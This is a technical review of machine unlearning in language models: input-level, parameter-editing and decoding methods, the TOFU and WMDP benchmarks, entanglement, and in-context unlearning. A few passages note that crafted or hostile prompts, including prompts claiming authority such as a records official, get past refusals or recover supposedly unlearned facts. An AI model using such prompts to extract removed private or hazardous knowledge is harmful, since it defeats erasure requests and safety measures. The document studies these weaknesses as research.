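# Input-level methods for removing learned data from language models

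## What unlearning is and where input-level methods act

Machine unlearning is the problem of making a trained model behave as if it had never seen some chosen part of its training data. The models discussed here are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Most unlearning methods train the model further to change its parameters, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. Input-level methods leave the parameters unchanged and change the model's input instead. They put examples, instructions or learned vectors before the user's question, or add noise to the numbers that represent the question inside the model.

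The oldest reason for unlearning is privacy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to demand the erasure of their personal data, and Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, point to similar rights in the United States and China. Deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, note that language models can also repeat what they memorized, including social security numbers. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, describe the typical person requesting erasure as a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article. They exclude presidents and pop stars because it is unclear what forgetting would mean for someone who appears throughout the training text.

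Copyright is another motive, because a model that has memorized a novel may continue it word for word when a user supplies the opening lines. Developers may also want to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to build a biological weapon. They usually train models to refuse questions about such topics, but attackers can get around refusals with carefully built prompts. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without the knowledge is safer, since an attacker who gets past the refusals has nothing to extract. They concede that removal has a drawback, because much security knowledge is useful to defenders as well as attackers.

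The sure way to meet any of these demands is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. Lizzo and Heck (2026) explain in their survey, *Unlearning in LLMs*, that this is prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. The data to delete is usually a tiny part of the whole, so nearly all of the money would be spent relearning text that nobody objected to. Requests also keep arriving, so the developer would have to pay for retraining again with each new batch.

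### The standard of success

The full training data $D$ has two parts. The **forget set** $D_f$ is the data whose influence unlearning should remove, and the **retain set** $D_r$ is the rest. In practice, "retain set" often means a small sample of the rest, because methods cannot train on all of it. The **retrained model** is what the same training procedure would have produced from $D_r$ alone. Researchers judge unlearning against this model, even though training it is impractical outside small experiments.

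Exact unlearning produces a model that is statistically indistinguishable from the retrained one. Developers can achieve this if they plan for it before training. SISA training, a scheme from 2021, splits the data into separate shards, trains one sub-model on each and combines their outputs, so a deletion request requires retraining only one sub-model. Lizzo and Heck judge such schemes rarely practical for today's language models because they need a special training pipeline and far more storage, and cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained. The alternative is approximate unlearning, which aims to come close to the retrained model with a small fraction of the computation. This is hard because the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep may share much of their structure in the network. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests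 this idea in controlled experiments.

Close in what sense? One could compare the parameters of the two models, or only their outputs. **Output-space unlearning**, which some papers call weak unlearning, settles for the outputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, adopt it because the users they have in mind can send prompts and read replies but never see the weights. Their condition is

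$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[m_i(h(x;\theta_u))]}{\mathbb{E}[m_i(h(x;\theta_r))]} \approx 1 .$$

Here $h(x;\theta)$ is the output for prompt $x$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. The subscripts $u$ and $r$ denote the unlearned and retrained models, and $m_i$ is any non-negative score from a chosen list, such as accuracy or overlap with a reference answer. The ratio of the two models' average scores should be near 1. This must hold separately on prompts from the forget set, prompts from the retain set, and general prompts unrelated to either.

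An unlearned model can fail this test by scoring too low as well as too high. Suppose the retrained model gets 25% of the forget questions right by guessing. An unlearned model that gets none right has a ratio of 0 and fails, as does one that gets 50% right and has a ratio of 2. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues reject the simplest remedy, a filter that returns a stock refusal to any question about the forget set. A model that had never seen the data would hardly ever answer that way; it would guess or make something up. In *CURaTE*, Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) use a looser goal that they call behavioral unlearning. It requires only that the system not output the flagged information, so a refusal is enough.

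The condition is lax in another respect, because it compares averages, so two models could get quite different questions right and still pass. It also covers only the scores that someone chose to compute. The denominator is unknown whenever the retrained model does not exist. Liu and colleagues then use an estimate, which for multiple-choice questions can be the score of random guessing.

### Three parts of a deployed model

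*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in use as a triple $f = (h, \pi, g)$. Here $h$ is an operator on the input (not the output function, as in the formula above), $\pi$ is the transformer network that holds the parameters, and $g$ is a decoding rule. An unlearning method can act on any of the three.

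Carmen Montenegro is an invented novelist from the TOFU benchmark, described later in this section. A model trained on her biography will answer historical fiction when asked "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?" In an ordinary deployment, $h$ passes the question on unchanged or fits it into a fixed template. The transformer then computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Where the answer should name the genre, the token "Historical" has by far the highest probability. The rule $g$ picks either the most likely token (greedy decoding) or a random one drawn according to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

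Input-level methods replace $h$. In-context unlearning puts a few solved examples before the question, including one that gives a wrong answer to that same question. Liu and colleagues run a classifier on each incoming prompt, and if it flags the prompt as belonging to the forget set, they add noise to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens. The noise is added after the network's first step has turned tokens into embeddings, so this method replaces $h$ only if that lookup counts as part of $h$. Hu and colleagues class it as prompt-based. Both methods leave the transformer unchanged and alter what it works from. If the method succeeds, "Historical" is no longer the most likely genre and the model outputs a different one. Some input-level methods only require sending text to the model, so customers of a company that doesn't share its weights can use them.

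Parameter-editing methods replace $\pi$. Montenegro's question reaches the network word for word, but further training has changed the parameters, so the network itself now gives "Historical" a low probability.

Decoding methods replace $g$. Unlearning from Logit Difference, a method from 2024, trains an auxiliary model to remember the forget set and do badly on everything else. At each decoding step, it subtracts $\kappa$ times the auxiliary model's logits from the original model's. In a made-up example, the original model gives "Historical" a logit of 9 and "Romance" a logit of 5, while the auxiliary model, which has memorized Montenegro, gives them 8 and 2. With $\kappa = 0.75$, the differences are 3 and 3.5, so greedy decoding now picks "Romance". On an unrelated question, the auxiliary model's logits should be nearly flat, so the subtraction changes little.

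In the input-level and the decoding case the original transformer stays in place, with whatever it has memorized.

### Four methods that edit the parameters

Later sections compare input-level methods with four parameter-editing methods. Here, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the question $x$. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$.

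**Gradient ascent** runs this backwards on the forget set. It minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)],$$

on the idea that if lowering the loss put the knowledge in, raising it will take the knowledge out. The trouble is that this objective has no floor, since the logarithm of a probability can fall forever. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that the gradient keeps a constant size even on an example that the model has already stopped predicting, so each further step moves the parameters about as far as the one before. In their 2024 experiments the model's general performance dropped quickly to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

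**Gradient difference** adds a counterweight. It minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)] - \mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)],$$

which pushes the model away from the forget answers and pulls it towards the retain answers at the same time. To keep the cost in proportion to the size of the forget set, Maini and colleagues draw one random retain example for every forget example. The first term is still unbounded.

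**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** deals with the missing floor. It takes a common method for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected half, with the forget answers in that role:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

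The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss can never go below zero, and the update from each example shrinks as the model becomes less likely to produce that answer. If $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets, differentiating gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r = 1$ and the factor is 1, the same as gradient ascent. With the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is still 0.77 when the answer has become a hundred times less likely. But $r$ refers to the probability of a whole answer, so it can shrink by dozens of orders of magnitude, and at $r = 10^{-30}$ the factor is 0.002. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.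 In practice people usually add a retain term to NPO as well.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** ignores the answers and works on the network's internal activations. Let $M_\theta(x)$ be the activations at one chosen layer, $M_0(x)$ those of the original model, $u$ a random direction of length 1, and $c$ and $\alpha$ constants. RMU minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - M_0(x)\rVert^2 .$$

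The first term pushes the activations for everything in the forget set towards one meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations for retained text where they were. Shkabrii and colleagues give the example of a TOFU author whose father was a florist and whose mother developed games. If the activations for both parents arrive at the same point, the later layers cannot distinguish them, and the model must give both the same occupation or none. Li and colleagues first published the method as CUT, which steered activations along a computed direction from "expert" to "novice". Later work, such as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), describes RMU as the version that uses a random direction.

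### TOFU, forget quality and model utility

To measure any of this, one needs data whose only route into the model is known. Maini and colleagues built TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, for that purpose. They had the language model GPT-4 write biographies of 200 authors who do not exist, with 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 in all. An early trial produced authors who were nearly all born in the 1970s and wrote books about "tides" and "whispers", so for the final set they fixed birthplace, genre, parents' occupations and other attributes in advance. A researcher first trains a model on all 200 authors and then tries to remove some of them:

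| Split | Authors to forget | Questions to forget |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 40 |
| 5% | 10 | 200 |
| 10% | 20 | 400 |

Because the authors appear only in this last, short round of training, the retrained model used as the standard of comparison takes little compute to produce. It is the same base model trained on only the remaining authors. This convenience largely explains why *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) could describe TOFU as the de facto testbed for the field. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) still uses it, running all three splits on Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. But TOFU is not very realistic, because a few thousand tidy questions learned at the end of training are not much like a name scattered through a web crawl.

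Both of TOFU's headline scores rest on a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question GPT-4 supplied a reworded correct answer $\tilde a$ and five wrong ones in the same mould; for Montenegro, one wrong answer has "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction". The truth ratio is

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat a|q)^{1/|\hat a|} \text{ over the wrong answers } \hat a}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}} ,$$

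where the exponent corrects for the length of the answer. A model that knows the fact has a ratio well below 1. The rewording matters, since a method might suppress the exact sentence from training and leave the fact itself untouched.

**Model utility** measures how well the model retains what it should keep. It combines three measures: the truth ratio (reversed so that higher is better), the probability of the correct answer, and the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference. Each is computed separately on questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world, which are progressively further from the forget set. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting scores, so a single very low score reduces it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

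**Forget quality** measures how well the target data has been removed by comparing the unlearned model directly with the retrained one. Each model yields one truth ratio for every forget question. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then plots, for each model, the share of ratios below any given value, and finds the widest gap between the two curves. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least that wide if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value under 0.05 conventionally counts as a detectable difference between the models, while a high value means the test detected none. Forgetting too much lowers the score, as does forgetting too little, because either widens the gap.

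A p-value depends on the number of questions, which makes scores on different splits hard to compare. With 40 questions, the test rejects at the 0.05 level only if the curves are about 0.30 apart, while with 400 a gap of about 0.10 is enough. The same imperfect imitation of the retrained model can therefore pass on the 1% split and fail badly on the 10% split. The score is also meaningless for some systems. Bae and colleagues drop the truth ratio from their evaluation because a filter that swaps in a refusal leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

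Maini and colleagues introduced TOFU in January 2024 and tested four baseline methods, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, on two 2023 models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. None of the methods reached a forget quality of 0.05, even on the 1% split. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports forget quality above 0.91 for several parameter-editing methods on the newer Llama-3.2-3B, but only under plainly worded questions. The model still revealed much of the information when given hostile prompts.

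### WMDP

The usual benchmark for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so random guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions; the public set has 3,668 according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). The benchmark is a proxy because the experts who wrote the questions wanted to avoid publishing a manual, so they asked about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge and left out the most sensitive items. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks the background to help an attacker, but a high score does not prove that it could help one.

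Li and colleagues built the forget set from biology papers and documents from the code-hosting site GitHub, not from the questions themselves, and used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. A method therefore has to generalize from related reading to questions not used in the unlearning. They left chemistry out of the unlearning because they doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this setup, with the same kinds of text.

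With no retrained model to compare with, Shkabrii and colleagues take 25% accuracy as the target. A score far below that would be a bad sign, because a model can only avoid the right option so consistently if it can still identify it. On Zephyr-7B, an open model from 2023, CUT reduced accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, a newer method, UUE, scored lower than RMU on both hazardous subjects, with slightly higher MMLU accuracy. Although the average loss on MMLU was small, the losses were large in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the target.

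## Why removing one piece of knowledge damages others

The usual explanation for losses like those in virology and computer security is entanglement, meaning that the knowledge a developer wants to remove is bound up with knowledge worth keeping. But researchers use the word for three different problems, and a method can avoid one without addressing the other two.

Suppose Lena Vogt, a children's heart specialist, asks a developer to remove what its model has learned about her. The model has also learned about Omar Diaz, who founded a clinic with her and has made no request.

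The developer runs gradient ascent on sentences about Vogt, which makes "cardiologist" less likely after her name. A network is likely to represent two cardiologists from the same clinic in similar ways, using many of the same parameters, so the update may also make "cardiologist" less likely after Diaz's name. The entanglement here consists of the network's shared parameters and representations, so another network trained on the same text might have less of it.

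Suppose instead that the developer finds an update that removes the statement of Vogt's profession and changes nothing else. The model still outputs that Diaz founded the clinic with Vogt, and that both founders were children's cardiologists. Anyone who obtains these two statements can work out Vogt's profession. The facts are entangled because one follows from the others, and this would be true even if the network stored each fact in a separate place.

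The scope of a removal request can also be unclear. A correct answer to "Who founded the clinic?" names both Vogt and Diaz, but Vogt's request does not specify whether the model should answer in full, name only Diaz or refuse. Measuring the network cannot settle this, so someone has to decide what the request covers.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes a similar distinction between inference and shared representations, and adds that damage through shared representations can affect what the model knows about people or things that seem unrelated to the request. A developer who checks the model's answers about Diaz, because of his obvious tie to Vogt, could miss damage to its answers about a stranger whom the network represents similarly. Someone might exploit this by requesting the removal of one thing in order to damage the model's knowledge of another.

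### Shared parameters and representations

To test whether shared structure makes unlearning harder, researchers need a measure of how much two sets of data overlap inside a model. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed one that later work calls the **Variance Entanglement Score** (VES):

$$\mathrm{VES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x\in D_r}\lVert \phi(x)-\mu_r\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}\lVert \phi(x)-\mu_f\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_f-\mu\rVert^2\right)} .$$

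Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector that represents example $x$ near the end of the network, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_f$ are the average vectors of the retain and forget sets, and $\mu$ is the average over both. The numerator measures how widely each set spreads around its own average, and the denominator measures how far the two averages lie from $\mu$, so a lower score means the sets are better separated. Suppose each set has a spread of 0.3 and each set's average lies at a squared distance of 0.1 from $\mu$. The score is then 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the squared distance increases to 0.3, the score falls to 2.

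Zhao and colleagues tested unlearning algorithms on image classifiers, using forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement scores. Every algorithm they tried did worse on the highly entangled sets. Performance dropped most for algorithms that teach the model a wrong label for each forgotten image, probably because the model also learns the wrong label for retained images with similar representations. But the three sets contained different images, chosen by their distance from the average image, so they may have differed in more than their entanglement.

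Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt removed that difficulty in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by varying the model while keeping the data and the unlearning algorithms the same. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia (about 3.7 billion tokens). They used the biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, as the forget set. They set aside medicine, chemistry and earth science as "adjacent" topics and used everything else as the retain set.

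To separate biology from other knowledge, Wybitul and colleagues used a training technique called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves a small part of every layer for biology, here one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units. Biology articles update only the reserved part. For a random tenth of the other articles, the technique switches the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. The remaining articles train the whole network. SGTM's inventors delete the reserved part after training, but Wybitul and colleagues kept it because they wanted only the separation. They trained six models, using SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the steps and ordinary training before that.

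To check that the separation was real, they ran 1,024 test passages for each pair of domains through every model, averaged the final layer's activations over each passage, and scaled each average to length 1. Biology moved away from the other topics as the share of SGTM steps rose, according to VES and two other measures of the distance between clouds of points. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%. The retained and adjacent topics also drifted apart slightly, although SGTM had treated them alike.

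The researchers applied three unlearning methods to each model: weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularization and RMU. Weighted gradient ascent is a version of gradient difference that gives the most weight to the tokens the model predicts most confidently. Weight divergence regularization trains on retained text while moving the parameters away from their original values. The researchers compared results at the point where the average loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which means the model typically gives the correct next token about two thirds of its former probability. The retain cost is the rise in loss on retained text at that point.

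| Method | Retain cost in the most separated models, compared with ordinary training | Cost on adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times lower | about 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularization | about 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges | lower, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | about 4 times lower | no clear difference |

The result for weighted gradient ascent is the most convincing of the three. Under RMU, damage to retained knowledge fell fourfold, but it was already small, about a hundredth of the damage under weight divergence regularization. The model with 20% SGTM steps also did about as well under RMU as the most separated models. Under weighted gradient ascent, the six models fell into two groups, those with up to 40% SGTM steps and those with 60% or more, so the experiment is better evidence for a difference between more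 and less separated models than for a smooth relationship between separation and damage.

This is still the most direct evidence that entanglement in the network causes collateral damage, but it comes from very small models, a single topic and one trained model at each level. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties besides entanglement. Location is an obvious candidate, because SGTM gathers biology knowledge into a small part of each layer, and knowledge stored in one place might be easier to remove even if its representations overlapped with those of other knowledge.

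### Facts that follow from other facts

In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model may no longer output that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but still output that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. The removed fact can still be inferred from these two, though not with certainty, because meteorites also form craters.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, tested whether models recover forgotten facts in this way. They had GPT-4 invent 12 people with ten private attributes each, and wrote two question-and-answer pairs for every attribute. One pair states the fact to forget, such as that John has asthma. The other gives a clue to it, such as that John uses a steroid inhaler. They then trained three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023, and applied gradient ascent:

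| Version | Learned | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| A | facts and clues | facts |
| B | facts only | facts |
| C | facts and clues | facts and clues |

Version A reproduced more of the forgotten answers than version B, and version C forgot them more thoroughly than version A. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that version A used the clues to reconstruct the facts. Their curves fit that explanation, but differences in the amount of text could also account for them. Version A was trained on twice as much text about each person as version B, which may have strengthened its memory of them, and version C received twice as much unlearning text as version A. Some of the clues were also poor. One says that John, whose blood type is A positive, donates to people with type O, which is medically wrong and unlikely to lead a model to the right blood type.

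The natural control would be a model trained on the clues alone. If it guessed asthma as often as version A did, inference would explain the result. This control is also the retrained model used as the standard for unlearning. If it can guess John's diagnosis from his inhaler without ever having seen the diagnosis, then an unlearned model that makes the same guess has met the standard, but a patient whose goal was to keep the diagnosis secret would not be satisfied.

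In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) set a stricter goal. They call a fact deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows, by a given set of logical rules, from the facts that the model retains. In their example, a model that must unlearn that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child must also lose either the fact that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father or the fact that Xavier is Camila's husband, because together these two facts imply the first.

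One test set contains 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules of deduction. For each of 55 target facts, *recall* is the share of the necessary removals that a method makes, and *accuracy* is the share of all other facts that survive. None of the four methods tested reached 80% on both measures, on models from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3-8B. The best accuracy at 80% recall was 77%, from gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, so removing a single target fact also removed nearly a quarter of the facts that should have survived. Family relationships, the same kind of fact as the targets, were damaged more than birthplaces and jobs.

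Those models are now old, but larger recent ones show the same conflict. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, with 100 facts about Harry Potter characters as targets for each model. One target might be that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from the fact that they have the same father. They searched each model for chains of facts that lead to a target, and compared three forget sets. The smallest held only the targets, and the largest added every supporting fact they had found. The third added just enough facts to break each chain, preferring those the model was least confident about. Removing one child's link to the father is enough to break the chain between Ron and Ginny.

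The results below are for NPO with a retain term. The score for broken chains runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success). Nearby facts are those within three steps of a target that support none of the chains found for it.

| Forget set | Broken chains (Qwen / Gemma) | Nearby answers unchanged | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 / 0.39 | 95% / 93% | 82% / 76% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 / 1.00 | 61% / 20% | 82% / 75% |
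| Targets and just enough supporting facts | 0.88 / 0.58 | 89% / 84% | 82% / 76% |

With the largest forget set, Gemma changed four fifths of its answers about nearby facts, but its MMLU score stayed almost the same. *PreUnlearn* (2026) also concludes from earlier work that fixed benchmarks such as MMLU can miss the damage unlearning does. Choosing the supporting facts carefully prevented most of this damage, but on Gemma it also left many of the chains usable.

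Some personal data can't be inferred from other facts. Hu and colleagues contrast factual knowledge with attributes such as postcodes and social insurance numbers. A person's insurance number can't be worked out from their birthday or from someone else's number, so a developer can remove it without looking for supporting facts. Knowledge of how to carry out a cyberattack is different because it overlaps with ordinary computer security and because harmless pieces of it can combine into something harmful. Hu and colleagues argue that findings about one kind of unlearning may not hold for the other.

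The contrast holds for data like theirs, where a program assigned each value at random. In real records, some values can be inferred from others. A postcode follows from a street address, and a diagnosis often follows from a prescription, as it does for John in *UIPE*. It matters whether the model has learned anything else that points to the value, and the label "private" is only a rough guide to that. Isolated values can also share representations. Hu and colleagues gave the same first name to groups of 20 people, partly to see whether unlearning one person's data would disturb the others'.

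### Whether well-connected facts survive

The studies so far suggest that a fact with many connections should be hard to remove. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, which they revised in 2026, found that this depends on the unlearning method. They studied two subjects: the Harry Potter novels and United States senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject they drew a graph that links characters, people, places and events when the source text mentions them together. The Harry Potter graph has 1,296 entries and 35,922 links. They then gave every prompt $x$ a score:

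$$\mathrm{DWIS}(x) = \sum_{n \in N_x} \mathrm{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\mathrm{hops}(n,R)} .$$

$N_x$ is the set of entries that the prompt names, $\mathrm{freq}(n)$ is the number of times it names $n$, and $\mathrm{hops}(n,R)$ is the number of links between $n$ and the nearest of a few central figures $R$. A prompt that names Harry Potter and a character two links from the nearest central figure, once each, scores $1 + 0.85^2 = 1.72$. Unlike VES, this score measures the prompt and the source text and doesn't use the model's internals.

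Shah and colleagues compared two unlearning methods. Who's Harry Potter (WHP), from 2023, trains the model to continue prompts about the target with generic text. GA+KL combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities on retained text. The experiments used 1,200 prompts per subject and four models from 2022 to 2024, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters.

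Before unlearning, models answered high-scoring prompts more factually, with correlations from +0.39 to +0.51. After WHP, the correlation was weaker but still positive, from +0.16 to +0.33. After GA+KL, it turned negative for every model on both subjects, from −0.14 to −0.25. Shah and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that a well-connected fact shares parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent updates those parameters repeatedly. WHP, on their account, suppresses the answer but leaves intact the path the model uses to reach it.

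A simpler explanation for part of the WHP result may be that WHP sometimes removed very little. The largest model's factual recall on the senators fell only from 55.5% to 50.6%, so the original correlation could easily have remained. GA+KL reduced the same model's recall to 29.4%. The negative correlations are consistent but weak. Even at −0.25, the score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall.

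To test for a causal effect, Shah and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts to raise or lower their scores, then gave the rewritten prompts to the same unlearned models. They used 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts for each subject.

| Original prompts | Rewriting | Factual recall after WHP | Factual recall after GA+KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring | raised the score | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
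| High-scoring | lowered the score | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

(The paper's main text labels these rows "Intervene to Low" and "Intervene to High", but its discussion and appendix show that low and high are the starting levels.) All four changes are in the direction expected from the correlations.

The published examples show that the rewriting added details, although it was meant to leave the content unchanged. For example, the rewritten version of "Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends during the battle" names the spell, two of the friends, the place and the battle. The graders estimated how much of each response was factual, so a model could score well by repeating details from the prompt. This might explain much of the increase from 0.11 to 0.69 under WHP, but it cannot explain why the same kind of rewriting lowered recall under GA+KL.

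Under GA+KL, models started with higher recall on high-scoring prompts (0.37) than on low-scoring ones (0.13), although a negative correlation suggests the opposite. Differences in style may explain this, since Shah and colleagues adjusted for style when they calculated the correlations. Prompts that claimed some authority, such as that of a Hogwarts records official, had the highest average scores and drew more facts than plain questions from every GA+KL model. The negative correlation therefore seems to hold among prompts of the same style, and it does not mean that prompts full of names are generally poor at extracting facts after gradient ascent.

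### Where a request ends

Even with a complete list of facts and rules, a request can leave open which facts to remove. In the Camila Flores example, deleting either the marriage or Wyatt's link to his father protects the target, and each option keeps a fact that the other deletes. Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of removals for more than half of the facts in their test set. There is no logical reason to prefer one set, but the choice may matter to the people whose facts are removed.

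Topics also overlap. Wikipedia's medicine and chemistry articles contain biology that is not labelled as biology. Wybitul and colleagues use this to explain the drift between their adjacent and retained topics. Using RMU to remove neighbouring subjects also lowered the model's accuracy in econometrics and jurisprudence. How much of that loss counts as damage depends on how broadly one interprets the removal request.

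The method that gives *UIPE* its name shows how far this judgement matters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues noticed that gradient ascent on John's diagnosis also weakened the model's memory of his medication. Their explanation is that training adjusts the parameters in similar directions for related facts. If $v$ is the change that unlearning makes to the parameters, and the directions for the two facts have a cosine similarity of 0.6, then $v$ moves the parameters 60% of its length in the direction that erases the clue. *UIPE* simply goes further the same way:

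$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta_{\mathrm{original}} + (1+\alpha)\,v, \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

On the 1% split of TOFU, this raised the forget quality of one gradient-ascent variant to nearly 1 with little loss of utility, but the gains were smaller on the larger splits. The method is meant to cause the spillover that Wybitul and colleagues count as a drawback. Losing the fact about the inhaler is part of thorough unlearning if John's request covers his medical history, but it is a side effect if the request covers only the diagnosis.

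An input-level method makes no update $v$, so it cannot spread damage through shared parameters. If a question about Omar Diaz reaches the network unchanged, the network computes the same probabilities as it did before Lena Vogt made her request. However, this avoids only one kind of entanglement. The facts about the clinic and its founders are still in the model, and a user can ask for them one at a time without mentioning Vogt's profession. The problem of scope also remains, and a method that uses a prompt detector has to address it by classifying every incoming question. The operator can widen the filter until it catches the supporting facts, but the system will then stop answering ordinary questions about Diaz and his clinic.

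## Unlearning by examples placed in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. For example, after seeing three film reviews, each labelled "Positive" or "Negative", it will label a fourth. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2024) was the first paper to use it for unlearning. Its method puts the examples the model should forget into the prompt with the wrong labels, which makes the model less confident in the correct labels.

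### Building the prompt

The operator first writes out each example to be deleted, with a randomly chosen wrong label, then adds $L$ other randomly chosen training examples with their correct labels. The user's query comes last, and the model predicts the next token. For question answering, the wrong label is an answer to another question in the dataset.

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model on film reviews, meaning that it trained an existing model further on them. One review, "A dull script and duller acting", had the label "Negative", and its writer now wants it deleted. With $L = 2$, the full prompt for a new review could be:

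```
A dull script and duller acting. Positive
A warm and very funny family film. Positive
I wanted my two hours back. Negative
The ending left the whole cinema in tears.
```

The first line of the prompt is the deleted review with its label changed, the next two are correctly labeled examples, and the last is the query. To check whether the model has forgotten the deleted review, a researcher uses that review as the query, so it appears in the prompt twice.

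The correct examples are meant to prevent overcorrection. In an invented example, a model retrained without this review would still have learned what "dull" means, and might give "Negative" a probability of 88%. The original model, which memorized the review, might give 99%. Unlearning should lower the 99% to 88%. A wrong label directly above the query could lower it to 30%, which would distinguish the model from a retrained one just as clearly as 99% does. It could also distort the model's predictions for other reviews. Correct examples bring the predictions back towards what the model would normally give.

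### The LiRA-Forget test

Pawelczyk and colleagues needed a test of forgetting that would catch errors in both directions, so they adapted LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. Membership inference means guessing whether a given example was in a model's training data. The adapted version, LiRA-Forget, tests whether an unlearned model can be distinguished from a retrained one.

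Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so repeated retraining produces a spread of slightly different models. Training followed by unlearning produces another spread. Let $p_r$ and $p_u$ be these two distributions. Given a single model $f$, the test has to decide between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: f \sim p_r \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: f \sim p_u .$$

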